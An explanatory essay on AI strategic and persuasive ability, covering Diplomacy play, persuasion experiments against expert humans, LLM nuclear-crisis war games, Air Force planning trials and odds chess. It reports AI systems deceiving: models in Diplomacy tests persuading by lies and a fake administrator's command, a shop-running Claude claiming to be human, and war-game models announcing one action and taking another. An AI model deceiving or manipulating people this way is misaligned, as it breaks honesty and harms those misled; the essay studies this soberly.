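Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because its gains reduced the other six players' shares. An equal share among seven players would be about 14.3 per cent, and Cicero averaged 1.8 times that.

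That put Cicero in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won a small tournament within the league. Bakhtin and colleagues called this human-level play. A superhuman player should reliably come first. Cicero played only 40 games in the league, and at least one participant had a better record, so the results couldn't show that it would.

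The conditions also helped Cicero. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and the developers suspect that this pressure hid some of its mistakes, such as messages that contradicted its own plans. No one told the players that they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. Cicero also considered only how a message would affect the current turn, and ignored how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

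Cicero may have won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and others that reached this conclusion.

### General language models at the same game

Cicero was built to play only Diplomacy, whereas Duffy and colleagues wrote software that describes the Diplomacy board in words so that any language model can play without special training. Each model they tested played France in 20 games, with a small model, Devstral-Small, playing the other six powers. Larger models generally scored higher, though their margins of error overlapped. They also made basic mistakes, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders as invalid.

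No people took part, so the results don't measure how these models compare with human diplomats. Instructions can make a large difference, though. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with ordinary instructions and 9 of 10 when told to attack and hardly ever stand still. It evidently had more ability than it normally used, at least against weak opponents.

The two best models in the test were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When the models could negotiate, these two scored about the same, but o3 stayed on much better terms with the other powers, even after it had built a large army. When the researchers removed all messages, o3 did clearly better than Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations had lowered its score, because it was reluctant to seize territory from its allies.

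Good relations and large gains can conflict in any negotiation, so describing a negotiator's skill requires both how much each agreement brings in and how often the talks end in agreement. A negotiator who demands 60 of the 100 coins and reaches a deal half the time averages 30 coins per negotiation. One who demands 50 and succeeds nine times in ten averages 45, but would rank lower if only completed deals counted.

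A skilled negotiator can also reduce a conflict by finding a trade. In a practice game against one of its developers, Cicero played France and was trying to get Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. Cicero said that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When the developer objected that both were impossible targets, Cicero described the fleet movements that would make Rome possible, and the developer agreed. The team picked this example because it went well, so it shows that Cicero could negotiate this way but not how often it did.

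Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion by itself. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, then gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to win some of them over using a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reason or appeals to fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command moved the other powers more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. But the other powers were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and a human ambassador would be very unlikely to obey a message just because it claimed to come from an administrator.

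### Persuasion experiments with people

In earlier tests, language models had debated about as well as skilled humans. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters gave it 51.2 per cent of the wins, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

Newer models did considerably better in the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint published in June and later revised. Almost 7,000 people recruited online held about 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group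 chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best in most groups could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people.

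| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

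The margins of error on AI's lead are about 1.5 points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the lead in any row. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. AI still failed to win over slightly more than half of these opponents.

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

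### Where the advantage came from

The AI systems wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the different groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. These correlations don't prove that the claims persuaded people, but the experiment with slower AI also suggests that they did.

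AI's advantage in these conversations seems to have come from speed and the knowledge to use it, rather than a deeper understanding of people. A persuader who can say five times as much in the same conversation will often win, just as a chess program gains by examining more positions. But speed helps less when people have days to reply or when a long answer would annoy them.

Scott Alexander argues that if the best people were close to a limit, they would bunch together. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no differences in persuasiveness among the elite debaters, which by Alexander's test suggests a nearby limit. There may well have been one, but it applied only to people typing, and the AI systems scored higher. A machine may therefore have room to improve even where the best humans perform about equally well.

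### Raising money, and how long the effects lasted

The last experiment tested whether people would give money, because they can change an opinion on a questionnaire without giving anything up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

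Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI.

The team contacted the participants again in September 2026. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 answered, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still 1.5 points ahead. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the experiment, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on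 how much they gave.

A shift that fades this much could still decide a close election if the conversation took place the day before. It would be less useful to a government that needs an ally to stay loyal for years, unless repeated conversations sustained it. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repetition would maintain the effect or strengthen it.

### Persuading people against their own interest

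In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They thought this especially likely if the trained people worked in teams with simple automated tools. Refuting the prediction would therefore require an experiment that compares AI with trained human persuaders and tests whether they can persuade people to do something that harms themselves.

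The new experiments meet the first condition but not clearly the second. Agreeing with a policy is not an action, and nothing suggests that the policies were bad for the participants. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is an action that costs money, but donors who care about children in need may be glad they gave. The debaters and canvassers also worked alone. Participants couldn't paste in text, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Since AI's lead depended on how much it could write, a team of people with a file of prepared answers might have caught up.

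A 2025 quiz experiment comes closer to meeting the second condition. According to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who earned bonuses for success. Some of the persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards wrong answers, and quiz takers who followed that advice earned less. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, not the trained people that the prediction specifies.

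As evidence against the prediction, *AI is not normal technology* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates. It also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. The debate experiment has the same gap as the policy experiments. The other cases don't show how much the chatbots contributed, or whether a trained manipulator would have had more or less influence.

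The prediction has not been disproved, but it has less support than before. One reason to believe it was that training and experience would let human persuaders match AI, but in text conversations they did not. For the prediction to hold, people would have to be much better at resisting AI when their own interests are at stake. They may be, since a person about to hand over their savings has more reason to be careful than one filling in a survey. A better test would use larger sums and human teams with the tools Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

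### Distrust, reputation and adaptation

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a stranger and didn't know the stranger might be a machine. In ordinary life people can refuse. A foreign minister might not negotiate with an AI system at all, and most voters will not spend 14 minutes reading political messages. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that reaching people may matter more than persuading them. They also cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But that study tested single messages, and someone could find a machine's argument convincing without trusting the machine to keep a treaty.

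A machine could avoid the problem by advising a person who does the talking. The coached debaters had studied the AI's answers for eight hours, and their results show that people don't easily absorb its methods, but a machine that supplies the words during the conversation might help them more. This would work best in writing, because in person people would notice the pauses and the speaker would still need to sound convincing.

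Office and reputation are harder to replace. People take a president's offer of an alliance seriously because the president commands an army, and they trust an old friend's advice because it has been good for years. All the persuaders in the experiments were strangers to their audience, so none had either advantage, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested. An AI system could earn a reputation by keeping its word over many deals, but that would take time, and its partners would need some assurance that the next version of the software would keep the same promises.

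People may also learn to resist. If audiences notice that a flood of facts is a sign of AI persuasion, they may discount it, and they could use their own AI systems to check the claims. The persuader can adapt, so it isn't obvious who would gain. But the target can stop reading, while a losing chess player has no similar way to avoid defeat. Anyone who ignores every message is safe from persuasion but misses the offers and warnings worth hearing.

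## War games, military planning and business trials

Ataraxos, the program that beat the best human Stratego player, learned from 163 million games, each with exact rules and an instant result. Napoleon, an unusually experienced commander, fought about 60 battles, and a government may fight only one major war in a generation. Company strategies and negotiations between states are also few, slow and hard to score.

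A skill learned in one setting may not transfer to another, so a machine that is superhuman at games may be no better than anyone else at real strategy. Real contests are too rare even to measure strategic skill. If a machine would win 60 per cent of wars against the best human generals from equal starting positions, researchers would need the results of about 200 such wars to tell it reliably from a machine that would win half.

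### Substitutes for real wars

Simulators provide as many trials as anyone wants, but a machine trained in one learns whatever wins there, including moves that work only because the simulator is wrong. If a war game underestimates how much fuel tanks burn, the machine will learn to plan advances in which real tanks would run out of fuel. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which presents a benchmark for software that writes military plans, acknowledges that the benchmark's check on losses is "not a validated combat model". A program scores how well each plan follows military doctrine by looking for certain features, and no expert judges the result.

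Historical cases are real, but nobody can rerun one with a different decision, and the outcome is usually in a language model's training data. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, describes a way around the second problem in *Will machines make strategy?*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. He asked a model whose training data stopped in the summer of 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine, which it did in February 2022. In nine of ten attempts, the model rated an invasion as likely, meaning a 60 to 79 per cent chance.

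That is a good answer, but ten attempts at one question still test only one event. Payne also knew the outcome when he chose the question. A model that predicted war after every military build-up would have done just as well, and only questions about build-ups that did not lead to invasion would reveal that fault.

Another possibility is that skills learned elsewhere will carry over. Developers train language models on text that includes histories, memoirs and business cases, and then train them further on mathematics and programming. The models can therefore write fluently about strategy, but someone can write well about generalship without being a good general.

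### Grading without a right answer

Experts could also read a plan and judge it. War gamers have done something similar for two centuries. In Kriegsspiel, a Prussian war game of the 1820s, officers settled each clash with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. An umpire with that much freedom strongly affects who wins.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much an AI umpire's freedom matters. He took 378 actions from nine games about an AI security incident. Each action came with a claimed chance of success, which the umpire turned into a number that a 20-sided die had to reach. He kept the die rolls fixed and had the same umpire, either Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, rule on every action twice.

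On the second run, 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes changed when the umpire started from the rulebook's number and could only adjust it, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when the umpire chose the number freely. A machine trained on the verdicts of an umpire who chose freely would therefore learn partly from noise.

These changes can have little effect on the overall score. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. A rulebook can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it always gives tanks too little fuel. The preprint covers a single exercise, so other war games may give different figures, and Epstein belongs to the organisation that runs the exercise.

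### Nuclear crises between language models

The most detailed recent test of language models in a strategic conflict comes from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn went like this:

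1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own ability to predict.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would really do.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and adjusted the balance of territory.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program scored each action from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead ended the game.

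| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 8 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 6 wins, 6 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 4 wins, 8 losses |

The table leaves out three games in which a model played a copy of itself. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Deadlines are therefore a plausible explanation, but the games with deadlines also differed from the others in their stories and stakes.

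The models did some things that people associate with skilled strategists. When stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once it moved to nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced. Its forecasts of the opponent's actions were off by an average of 85 points on the roughly 1,100-point scale.

But these forecasts failed at decisive moments. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without carrying them out, so Claude thought its resolve was weak and expected at most a demonstration of nuclear weapons. Facing certain defeat with one turn left, GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won. Claude had judged its opponent's past behaviour correctly but missed how the deadline had changed what the opponent stood to lose.

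No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. Payne attributes both cases to simulated accidents that made its actions more extreme than it had chosen, though some of his footnotes say it chose all-out war.

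Payne thinks the results support the theory that the side more willing to escalate gains the advantage. But the program gave territory to the side that escalated further, so its rules partly produced that advantage. Models trained in this game would learn to escalate whether or not escalation works in a real crisis.

Language models have also been quick to escalate in other war games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study of five models that chose among 27 actions during a simulated 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, and none reduced the conflict over the course of a simulation. The amount of escalation varied widely between models.

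Payne's tournament ranks three models against each other, but because no people played, it can't show whether any of them would do better than a human leader.

### Comparisons with human players

Two other studies did include people. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models received the same briefing and each simulated whole teams, including their discussions, in 80 games.

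For each of 21 possible actions, Lamparth and colleagues checked whether a model chose it about as often as the human experts did. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The oldest and weakest model was therefore the closest to the experts, which suggests that similarity to experts is a poor measure of ability. Lamparth and colleagues did not claim that it measures ability, since they designed the crisis to have no best action.

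The simulated teams also argued very little. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the players' decisions. A real team includes people who notice different dangers and object to bad ideas, so a model whose simulated players rarely disagree may lose one of the main advantages of a team.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2. The human players were groups of American graduate students, who were less experienced than Lamparth's participants. They played four exercises, which covered Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. Six models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions.

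In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Since each list had three to six options, random choice would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models' second-round agreement was hardly better than chance. Part of the fall is probably because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round.

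Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices by citing stability, cooperation and lower risk, with little attention to how an enemy might exploit them. As in the earlier study, nobody measured whether the models or the people chose better.

*WGSR-Bench* (2025) counted the wins of an agent built on a language model, which fought computer-controlled opponents in 16 war-game scenarios. The agent won an average of about 19 per cent of its games against the red opponent and 63 per cent against the blue one. In several scenarios it lost every game against red and won most or all against blue. When one side has such an advantage, a single win rate is a poor measure of skill, so a fair test must have each player play both sides.

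### Plans for the US Air Force

The US Air Force has compared AI systems with serving military personnel in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The AI systems write courses of action, which are outline plans for problems such as striking a target or moving aircraft after an attack on their base. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. The tools' solutions were about as accurate as people's.

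DASH 3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, involved seven teams of developers, along with personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

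This compares the best of several tools with the typical human result. Comparing the best human team with the best tool, or the typical team with the typical tool, would have been fairer. Neither Henley's article nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives the number of plans used to calculate the percentages.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and data, and people forgot or misremembered some of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data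 and rewritten the instructions so that its software could read them.

DASH 3 therefore shows an advantage in absorbing new information quickly, which matters in war. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because the score measured whether a plan was workable, not whether it would have beaten an enemy who was also planning. Staff also had to add weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

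Ohlund reported no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make with confidence. Other Air Force tests did find them, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported. He also said that none of the tools was ready for use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. If every step were 97 per cent reliable and errors were independent, only about two plans in three would get through all 13 without an error:

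0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

People could catch some of these errors along the way. The Air Force has started testing longer sequences, and DefenseScoop describes a DASH war game that linked three tools. The first identified objects from incoming reports, the second chose forces to deal with them, and the third wrote the plans.

### Running a shop

Success is easier to measure in business than in war because the owner can count the money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. It researches products, emails suppliers and sends instructions to a second agent, which fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash.

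*AutoVend* (2026) makes the task harder with a network of machines that share a warehouse. Each restocking visit costs money, and goods left in the warehouse earn nothing. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a program that followed fixed stocking rules. Such a rule might be to refill a machine whenever it has fewer than ten bottles left.

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

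These customers were unusual because they enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. But this also makes the trial more like strategy, because they were looking for weaknesses, as the people who learned to beat KataGo did.

For the second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and made several other changes, including adding an AI manager, named Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve the shopkeeper's decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, and the shop began to make money. Because Anthropic made several changes at once, the result doesn't show which ones helped. No human ran the same shop for comparison, and the trial included no rival business competing for its customers.

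### Reliability over longer tasks

A strategist has to keep a plan on course for months. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a related ability. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated GPT-5's at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered some recent figures by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

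Success half the time is a low standard for a military plan. As a rough model, suppose the chance of a fatal error is the same in every hour of work. A system with a horizon of h hours then completes a task of t hours with probability

P = 0.5^(t/h)

With a horizon of 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability, a model would complete 80 per cent of five-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take about 14 minutes. Task length may fall even faster as the required reliability rises. In METR's original 2025 measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent reliability and about 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

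METR's tasks are mostly software work. A program can usually check the result, and no opponent is trying to make the work fail. A long horizon therefore suggests that a model can carry out a complicated plan, but it is only weak evidence that the model would choose a good one. The simple formula also doesn't account for strategists' ability to recover from many mistakes if they notice them in time.

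### What scholars of strategy dispute

Some scholars doubt that this progress will lead to a machine strategist. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that military planners simply assume computers can reproduce human intelligence. It presents the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop's argument that computers follow rules without understanding what their symbols mean. He expects them to keep improving but always to be prone to stupid mistakes and unable to carry knowledge from one field to another.

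The article's examples date from 2023 or earlier. In one, US marines turned somersaults and hid under cardboard boxes to get past a system for detecting people. The writer takes no side on Bishop's argument, which rests partly on a decades-old philosophical dispute about understanding.

A machine can win without understanding anything in Bishop's sense, as chess programs do. His prediction about stupid mistakes matters more to strategists, as the attack on KataGo shows. But people make serious mistakes too, so a machine could be the better strategist if its mistakes were rarer or harder to exploit.

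Payne's essay also distinguishes structured problems, where machines are strong, from understanding other people, where they are weaker. Protesters in San Francisco stopped self-driving cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A human driver would have guessed what the protesters were doing and removed the cone. Payne thinks language models may narrow this gap, because human language contains a lot about how people think. When he questioned a model about Ukraine, its answers covered Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights, and disagreed in places with a leading expert on Russia.

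A strategist must know facts about people and also decide which ones matter in a new situation. In Payne's example, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy argued against a surprise attack on Cuba because it would be like Pearl Harbor. General Curtis LeMay argued that anything less would be like the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Both knew the same history, and their advice depended on which part they thought applied.

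Strategists also have to choose their goals, which Payne regards as part of the larger challenge in war, beyond finding and hitting targets. In his tournament, for example, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a crisis over an alliance. Neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns, while one slowly lost territory. By the game's score, the losing side played badly, but a real government might prefer losing some territory to risking a nuclear war.

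A better reasoner can find better ways to reach a goal, but if the goal is wrong, it may only reach a bad result faster. People also disagree about goals, so no test can show that a machine is superhuman at choosing them unless the judges first agree on what counts as a good choice. This limit on testing doesn't show that machines must be worse than people at choosing goals.

The third difficulty is what the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many small things that go wrong when a plan is carried out. Trucks break down, orders arrive late, and tired officers misread them. Payne's tournament included a simple form of friction, in which an action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme by accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. The models accounted for them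 and sometimes tried to gain an advantage by looking reckless. But real friction takes many forms that no designer has listed, and much of it makes a force do less than its commander ordered.

*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026), a book chapter by a researcher at the policy institute RAND, considers what would happen if governments relied on AI for strategy. Mazarr gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini a series of scenarios and let them respond to each other's moves. He expects AI strategists to make dozens of moves a day as they look for small advantages. He thinks their moves could gradually lead to conflict, even if the models can identify that risk. Leaders might then be unable to follow events, or afraid to step in.

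Mazarr calls his experiments anecdotal because he ran only a few scenarios. His concern applies even if machines are not good strategists, since governments could hand decisions to them for speed and convenience, and then find that their rivals had done the same.

### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters about AI in April and May 2026, and published their answers in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey's definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

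The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said separately that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These dates aren't forecasts of a superhuman strategist. One could arrive earlier, because it wouldn't have to be good at every other job, or later, because the best generals and negotiators are far above the 90th percentile of their professions.

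### A contest nobody has held

Researchers have measured how quickly machines write plans, how often those plans are workable, how closely models' choices resemble people's, and which of three models wins a fictional crisis. None of these trials pitted a machine against leading human strategists in a realistic conflict.

Such a test is possible. Experienced teams with their own staff could play a machine in a few hundred war games, swapping sides after each one. The organisers could write new scenarios, and the umpires could rule without knowing which side was human. To test whether the skill carries over, the organisers could train the machine in one simulator and hold the games in another, built by different people with different assumptions about war.

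## What better reasoning can do against greater resources

A contest can be so one-sided that better thinking makes no difference. In chess, even a perfect player with a lone king will lose to a competent player with a king and rook. An ideal strategist leading a tiny army or a hated political party might likewise have no winning plan.

Most contests are less extreme. A real opponent makes mistakes, and each mistake loses some of the advantage that greater resources provide, so a large enough lead in skill can make up for a shortage of resources. Nobody has measured how large a shortage skill can overcome in war or politics, but chess players have measured it in their game.

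### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

In odds chess, the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that learned through self-play, for such games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them on his home computers, reported two matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (both 2025). *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the score of an unofficial match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The other results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). A time limit of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

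| Leela's missing piece | Time limit | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3+2 | Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Knight | 15+10 | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Rook | 3+2 | Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Rook | Mostly 3+2 | Players in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 90+30 | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

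The last two scores are similar, but Leela earned them against opponents of different strength. The top-50 players had an average rating of 2,714, so Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 against them. In the slow games it performed at 2,321, even though it used little of its own time. Giving people longer to think therefore lowered Leela's performance rating by nearly 600 points.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from these games that, in slow chess, a player rated about 2,400 would be an even match for Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. The very best players are rated well above 2,600, so with an extra knight and enough time they should still beat a machine that they could hardly ever beat from an equal position. The estimate for knight odds is uncertain because the tournament included only two slow games with that handicap, both of which Leela won.

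Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put Leela's level without its queen between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on the time limit. Kaufman, who is 78, wrote in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that he generally loses fast games at queen odds and wins slower ones.

In March 2026, a $300 prize was offered to the first titled player to beat the chess engine Leela over 30 fast games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14.

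In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, a chess programmer objected that fast games prove nothing, because people in a hurry overlook simple threats. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. The objection matters less for contests in which people have to hurry, such as air defence, than for planning a campaign over several months, which is more like slow chess.

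Results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength further. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela also moves quickly, which tempts its opponents to move quickly too.

### How Leela catches up

From a lost position, Leela can recover only if the opponent makes mistakes, so its developers trained it to provoke them. Kaufman and a fellow developer explain that one network plays a piece down against another that imitates human play. Over 100,000 or more games, the first network learns which moves people tend to miss. It also avoids even exchanges, because having 8 pieces against 9 is better than having 4 against 5, and a crowded board gives the opponent more chances to go wrong.

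Searching further ahead can make Leela worse at odds games against people. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions improved as the search grew to about 800 positions per move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds, then began to play like an ordinary engine. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. With enough search, Leela finds the answer to each of its own traps and stops setting them. A new search method that assumes human-like replies added about 150 Elo points against people.

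Knowing the opponent can therefore be worth a lot of material. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, was already far better than any human at normal chess, but at knight odds against grandmasters it won only 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Leela scored 83 per cent against Lenderman with the same handicap and time limit. The opponents were different, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

Recovering from a disadvantage in resources also depends heavily on the opponent's mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. But a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 normal games of chess in their life beat it within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. After a few exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that the beginner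 could check each one for danger. Better reasoning needs a range of possible actions to choose from, and resources provide much of that range.

### Outnumbered three to one

In war, the best-known formula for weighing skill against numbers comes from the engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it during the First World War. Let B and R be the sizes of a blue and a red force. Each blue fighter puts b enemies out of action per hour, and each red fighter puts out r. The losses are then

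dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

As both forces shrink, bB² − rR² stays the same, so blue wins a fight to the finish if bB² is greater than rR². If 100 blue fighters face 300 red ones, blue wins only if b is more than nine times r, because three squared is nine. If b is exactly nine times r, both sides are destroyed. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) makes the same point for the two-to-one case. If the fighters were equally good, the 300 would wipe out the 100 and lose only about 17 of their own.

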